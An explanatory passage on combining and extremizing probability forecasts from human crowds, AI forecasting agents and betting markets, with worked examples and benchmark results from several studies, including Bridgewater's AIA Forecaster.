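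Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, explain the problem in terms of information. The more a calibrated forecaster knows, the more its forecasts vary from question to question. A forecast that used everyone's information would therefore vary at least as much as the best-informed forecaster's, but averaging reduces variation. In this example, the variance is 0.09 for a single forecaster, 0.061 for the average and 0.132 for the forecast that uses both signals. The median also reduces variation.

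### How far to move the forecast

The usual remedy is to extremize the log-odds pool by multiplying the mean log-odds by a factor d:

L = d × mean of ln(pᵢ/(1−pᵢ))

A probability of 0.80 has log-odds of 1.386. Multiplying by d = 2 gives 2.773, or a probability of 0.94, which is correct for the two independent forecasters. For copies, the correct factor is d = 1, which leaves the probability at 0.80.

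*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why averages of people's forecasts should be moved closer to 0 or 1. Random errors in forecasts near 0 or 1 pull the average towards the middle. People also forecast cautiously because they know they have seen only part of the evidence, and their forecasts don't account for what the rest of the crowd knows. Using the median avoids the effect of the random errors, and averaging log-odds arguably does too, but neither removes the effect of the caution. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) tested a formula with one adjustable number on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people. The formula beat several widely used ways of combining forecasts.

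The right factor depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. Suppose the two forecasters in the example receive the same signal on some questions and independent signals on the rest, and the operator cannot tell the two kinds of question apart.

| Share of questions with the same signal | True probability when both say 0.80 | Correct factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.94 | 2.00 |
| 25% | 0.89 | 1.54 |
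| 50% | 0.86 | 1.29 |
| 75% | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| 100% | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The factor falls quickly at first, so even moderate overlap removes most of the reason to extremize. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) derives a general version, in which the weights on the forecasts should add up to the effective number of forecasters, calculated from the correlation of their evidence instead of their errors. For ten forecasters, the total falls from 10 to about 1.2 as that correlation rises from 0 to 0.8.

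Shared evidence can even make an average too extreme. In an example based on one by Lichtendahl and colleagues, two analysts estimate the chance that the next loan will default. They start with no opinion about the default rate, so an analyst who has seen k defaults among n loans estimates (k + 1)/(n + 2). The first analyst saw both of the two loans they observed default, and estimates 0.75. The second saw one of two loans default, and estimates 0.50. The average is 0.625.

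If the four loans are all different, three of the four defaulted, and the best forecast is 4/6, or 0.67. If the analysts have one loan in common, it must have defaulted, because both of the first analyst's loans did. The average counted that default twice, but there are only three loans, two of which defaulted, so the best forecast is 3/5, or 0.60.

The starting point also matters. Satopää and Ungar warn that extremizing should move a forecast away from the base rate, which is often not 0.5. In their example, it rains on 20% of days and the average forecast for tomorrow is 0.30. The forecasters have evidence that rain is more likely than usual, so the correction should raise the forecast. A formula centred on 0.5 lowers it. If two forecasters with independent evidence both say 0.30, the true probability is 0.42, and the ordinary formula with d = 2 gives 0.16. The formula that works is

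L = L₀ + d × (mean log-odds − L₀)

where L₀ is the log-odds of the base rate. This is a practical concern for AI forecasters, since only a third of the yes-or-no questions in the spring Metaculus tournament resolved Yes.

### The same correction for betting pools

The longshot bias also leaves probabilities too close to the middle, so the same kind of correction applies. In Whelan's model of a betting pool, with beliefs spread ten points either side of the truth, the price's distance from 0.5 is too small by a factor of 1.2. Multiplying that distance by 1.2 corrects a price of 0.83 to the true probability of 0.90.

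Correcting real racetrack odds requires a base rate well below 0.5. Platt scaling with a factor of about 1.2 matches how often both favourites and longshots won in the American data. It leaves a probability of 0.18 unchanged, close to the crossover that Griffith found. A formula centred on 0.5 would lower a strong favourite's implied probability of 40%, even though such horses win about 46% of the time.

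Stable miscalibration is therefore a weaker objection to stake weighting than it looks. In Luo and colleagues' experiment with one informed copy of Aloe, learned stakes were worse calibrated than equal weights but much more accurate. The operator could use past results to correct much of that miscalibration, but no rescaling of the equally weighted forecasts would make them as good at picking the right answer.

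### The AIA Forecaster

*AIA Forecaster* (2025), from the hedge fund Bridgewater, reports the most detailed test of these corrections on an AI system. Ten agents, all running OpenAI's o3 (now an old model), research a question separately and each give a probability. A supervisor then tries to settle their disagreements, and a fixed formula extremizes the result. The researchers tested each step on 498 ForecastBench questions.

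| Way of producing one forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One agent | 0.1182 |
| Mean of ten agents | 0.1140 |
| Median of ten agents | 0.1138 |
| Mean without the highest and lowest forecasts | 0.1142 |
| Supervisor picks the best of the ten | 0.1191 |
| Supervisor reads all ten and writes its own forecast | 0.1168 |
| Supervisor also searches for missing facts | 0.1125 |

Averaging helped, and the kind of average made no practical difference. On a larger set of questions, most of the gain came from the first five agents. Asking a language model to judge the ten forecasts worked less well than averaging them, because the model gave too much weight to outliers.

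The supervisor that improved on the mean listed the points on which the agents disagreed, such as the base rate for an event, and ran new searches to settle them. It then gave a new forecast and rated its confidence in the change. The system used the new forecast only if the rating was high and otherwise kept the mean. The gain over the mean was just 0.0015, and the researchers give no confidence interval for it.

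Statistical correction had a larger effect. The researchers compared four methods. Platt scaling, in its simplest form, multiplies the log-odds of the mean forecast by a factor d, while log-odds extremizing multiplies the mean of the log-odds by d. Isotonic regression fits past results with a step function that never decreases, and ordinary least squares fits them with a straight line. They fitted the corrections on either the other questions in the same benchmark or an older, separate set of questions. They also tried a fixed factor of √3 (about 1.73), which the computer scientists Neyman and Roughgarden had proposed on theoretical grounds.

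| Correction | Fixed factor of √3 | Learned from the same benchmark | Learned from other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Log-odds extremizing | 0.1085 | – | – |
| Isotonic regression | – | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |
| Straight line | – | 0.1119 | 0.1125 |
| None | 0.1140 | – | – |

Multiplying the log odds by √3 turns a forecast of 0.60 into 0.67, 0.70 into 0.81 and 0.90 into 0.98. Most of the improvement came from forecasts between 0.6 and 0.8 or between 0.2 and 0.4, which are usually on the correct side of 0.5 and can still move substantially toward 0 or 1.

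The last column is closest to what an operator would face. Platt scaling kept just over half its gain when the factor came from other questions. Isotonic regression, which is much more flexible, kept almost none.

The full system scored 0.1076, against 0.1110 for the median superforecaster, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.15). Extremizing also improves superforecasters' forecasts, so the researchers applied the factor that suited those forecasts best, 1.72, and the AI system at √3 still scored better. The comparison of corrections also lists a score of 0.1076 for Platt scaling, so it is hard to tell how much the supervisor adds once the forecasts have been extremized.

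The best factor for this system, in hindsight, was 2.27, which is surprisingly large. Ten agents that run the same model are near-copies, apart from what their separate searches turn up, so the theory of shared evidence implies a factor not far above 1. The researchers attribute the gap to the model's hedging, which probably came from how OpenAI trained it. When asked whether the swimmer César Cielo would keep a world record, o3 calculated that the chance was above 99%, then answered 97% to allow for unknowns. Extremizing here mostly undid each agent's caution, which a different model might not share.

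### Adding a market price

Many questions already have a probability from a betting market, so the operator can also correct that price with a model's forecast. William Benter, a professional gambler, published the classic method for horse races in 1994. It has two steps. An analyst first builds a model that estimates each horse's chance fᵢ from facts such as its past performances. The analyst then combines fᵢ with the chance πᵢ implied by the public odds:

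cᵢ = fᵢ^α × πᵢ^β / (sum of fⱼ^α × πⱼ^β over all the horses)

The weights α and β are the values that would have best predicted past winners. In a two-horse race, the formula is a log-odds pool of the model's and the public's probabilities. The weights need not add up to 1, so the same fit also corrects the longshot bias.

In the earlier race, the public put 60%, 30% and 10% of its money on horses A, B and C. With α = 0 and β = 1.2, the model has no influence and the formula gives 64%, 28% and 8%, which nearly undoes the bias in that example. If the model gives the horses 50%, 40% and 10%, and the fitted weights are α = 0.4 and β = 0.8, the result is 61%, 32% and 8%. B is then more likely to win than the public's bets imply, but a bet on it still returns an average of only 0.85 per unit after the track's 20% cut. Benter needed larger disagreements than this to make money, and reported significant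 profits over five years of real betting.

Bridgewater's researchers tried a simpler blend, a linear pool of the market price and the AI forecast with weights that add up to 1. They tested it on 322 questions from an active prediction market, each asked at five dates.

| Forecast | Brier score | Weight in the blend |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | 0.126 | 0.33 |
| Market price | 0.111 | 0.67 |
| Blend | 0.106 | – |

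The AI system was less accurate than the market, but combining their forecasts was more accurate than using the market alone. On 76 easier market questions from ForecastBench, the AI system got a weight of 0.87, and the blend scored worse (0.079) than the system alone (0.075). But the system scored 0.075 when its prompt included the market price and 0.085 when it didn't, so the blend was probably adding the price a second time.

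Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, work out when a weaker forecaster can help. Let g be the existing forecast and f the model's, and move the existing forecast part of the way towards the model:

h = g + λ(f − g)

The best λ depends on whether the existing forecast tends to be wrong in the direction of the disagreement. It is

λ = average of (f − g)(y − g) / average of (f − g)²

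Suppose a market's probability is 0.70 and a model's is 0.55, and that when the model is this far below the market, the market is on average 0.03 too high. Then λ = 0.03/0.15 = 0.2, and the best forecast is 0.67. The model is much further from the truth than the market, but its disagreement still helps correct the market's probability.

Tiwari and colleagues tested this on 4,974 resolved questions from prediction markets, forecasting sites and statistical series. They gave four open models, two from OpenAI's gpt-oss family and two Llama models, only the question, the date and the rules for settling it. For each source, they fitted weights for the existing forecast and the four models' forecasts. If a source had few resolved questions, they pulled its weights towards the overall weights. They then recalibrated the combined forecast with isotonic regression.

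| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Best model alone | 0.0946 |
| Existing forecast, recalibrated | 0.0757 |
| Combination, same weights for every source | 0.0743 |
| Combination, separate weights for each source | 0.0732 |

The best model was 25% worse than the existing forecast, yet the combination improved on that forecast by 3.35% (95% confidence interval 1.80% to 4.90%). Rescaling cannot explain this gain, because the researchers had recalibrated the existing forecast too. It might explain the gain in the study of model pairs by Peng and colleagues. More flexible methods, including one based on decision trees, were not better by a statistically significant margin.

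The gain was largest on questions that few people had forecast. The models' total weight averaged 0.20 for the quarter of market and crowd questions with the least participation and 0.03 for the quarter with the most. On Polymarket, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero. Models can probably add less to busy markets, although Tiwari and colleagues point out that participation is not a direct measure of accuracy.

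The gain available from combining also depended on the models forecasting independently. It fell by about half when the researchers showed them the existing forecast, which is another reason to keep market prices out of the prompts.

The models' stated confidence did not help in deciding when to trust them. The researchers compared pairs of questions, one where a model beat the existing forecast and one where it did not. Confidence was higher on the question where the model won between 46% and 50% of the time, no better than chance. A measure based on past results was higher on that question 68% of the time.

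These gains may not carry over to live forecasting. The models answered after the events had happened, so some answers could have been in their training data, although the researchers excluded questions from before each model's cut-off date. On a later set of 1,173 questions, the improvement was similar in size (0.0023) but could have been due to chance.

### When a correction makes things worse

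Correcting the combined probability requires resolved questions, though fewer than estimating a full set of weights. If the forecasters are independent, events that a pool puts at 0.80 happen 94% of the time, and an operator needs about 30 resolved questions at that probability to detect the difference. If the forecasters share a signal half the time, the events happen 86% of the time, and detecting the difference takes about 200 questions. Tiwari and colleagues' method leaves the existing forecast unchanged until 150 questions have resolved, and starts to recalibrate only after another 150 or so.

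Theory does not remove the need for data. In *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, Chen, Peng and Tang (2026) looked for a rule that combines two forecasts safely however those forecasts were produced. They judged each rule by its largest extra squared error compared with a forecaster who knows the signals behind both forecasts and how they relate to the event. If the signals are independent given the underlying situation, a log-odds pool keeps the extra error below 0.026, and no rule can keep it below 0.023. If the signals can be related in any way, no rule does better by this measure than always answering 0.5.

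Correcting a combined probability cannot restore information that the individual forecasts leave out. For example, two fair coins are tossed independently, each of two forecasters sees a different coin, and the event happens if the coins match. Both forecasters always say 0.50, and both are calibrated. Anyone who saw both coins would know the answer, but no formula can recover it from two forecasts of 0.50.

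Drift is a more common problem, because a factor learned from one generation of models may be wrong for the next. The best factor for o3 was above 2, whereas the models in Douven's test were overconfident, so their forecasts needed pulling back towards the middle. In Peng and colleagues' study, newer models needed little rescaling. In Metaculus's survey of bot makers in its spring 2026 tournament, bots with code to extremize their forecasts tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.30 across 41 bots). That result is not significant after allowing for the 33 features in the survey, and makers who extremize may differ in other ways, but it gives no support to extremizing by default. Refitting the factor as questions resolve would limit the damage, but the factor would then rest on a shorter record.

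The correction is most dangerous when forecasters share errors, because it treats their agreement as evidence. Suppose the pooled probability is 0.80 and the operator applies a factor of √3, which raises it to 0.92. If the forecasters have independent signals and the true probability is 0.94, the expected Brier score improves by 0.019. If they are copies and the true probability is 0.80, it worsens by 0.014. If they share a signal half the time, the correction makes almost no difference. A single factor for the whole pool also cannot adjust to questions on which every forecaster read the same article.

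Extremizing also magnifies deliberate interference. In the earlier example, a company with a large enough stake moved the combined probability from 0.65 to 0.75. Extremizing by a factor of √3 would turn 0.65 into about 0.75 and 0.75 into about 0.87, so the same stake would move the published figure by twelve or thirteen points instead of ten.
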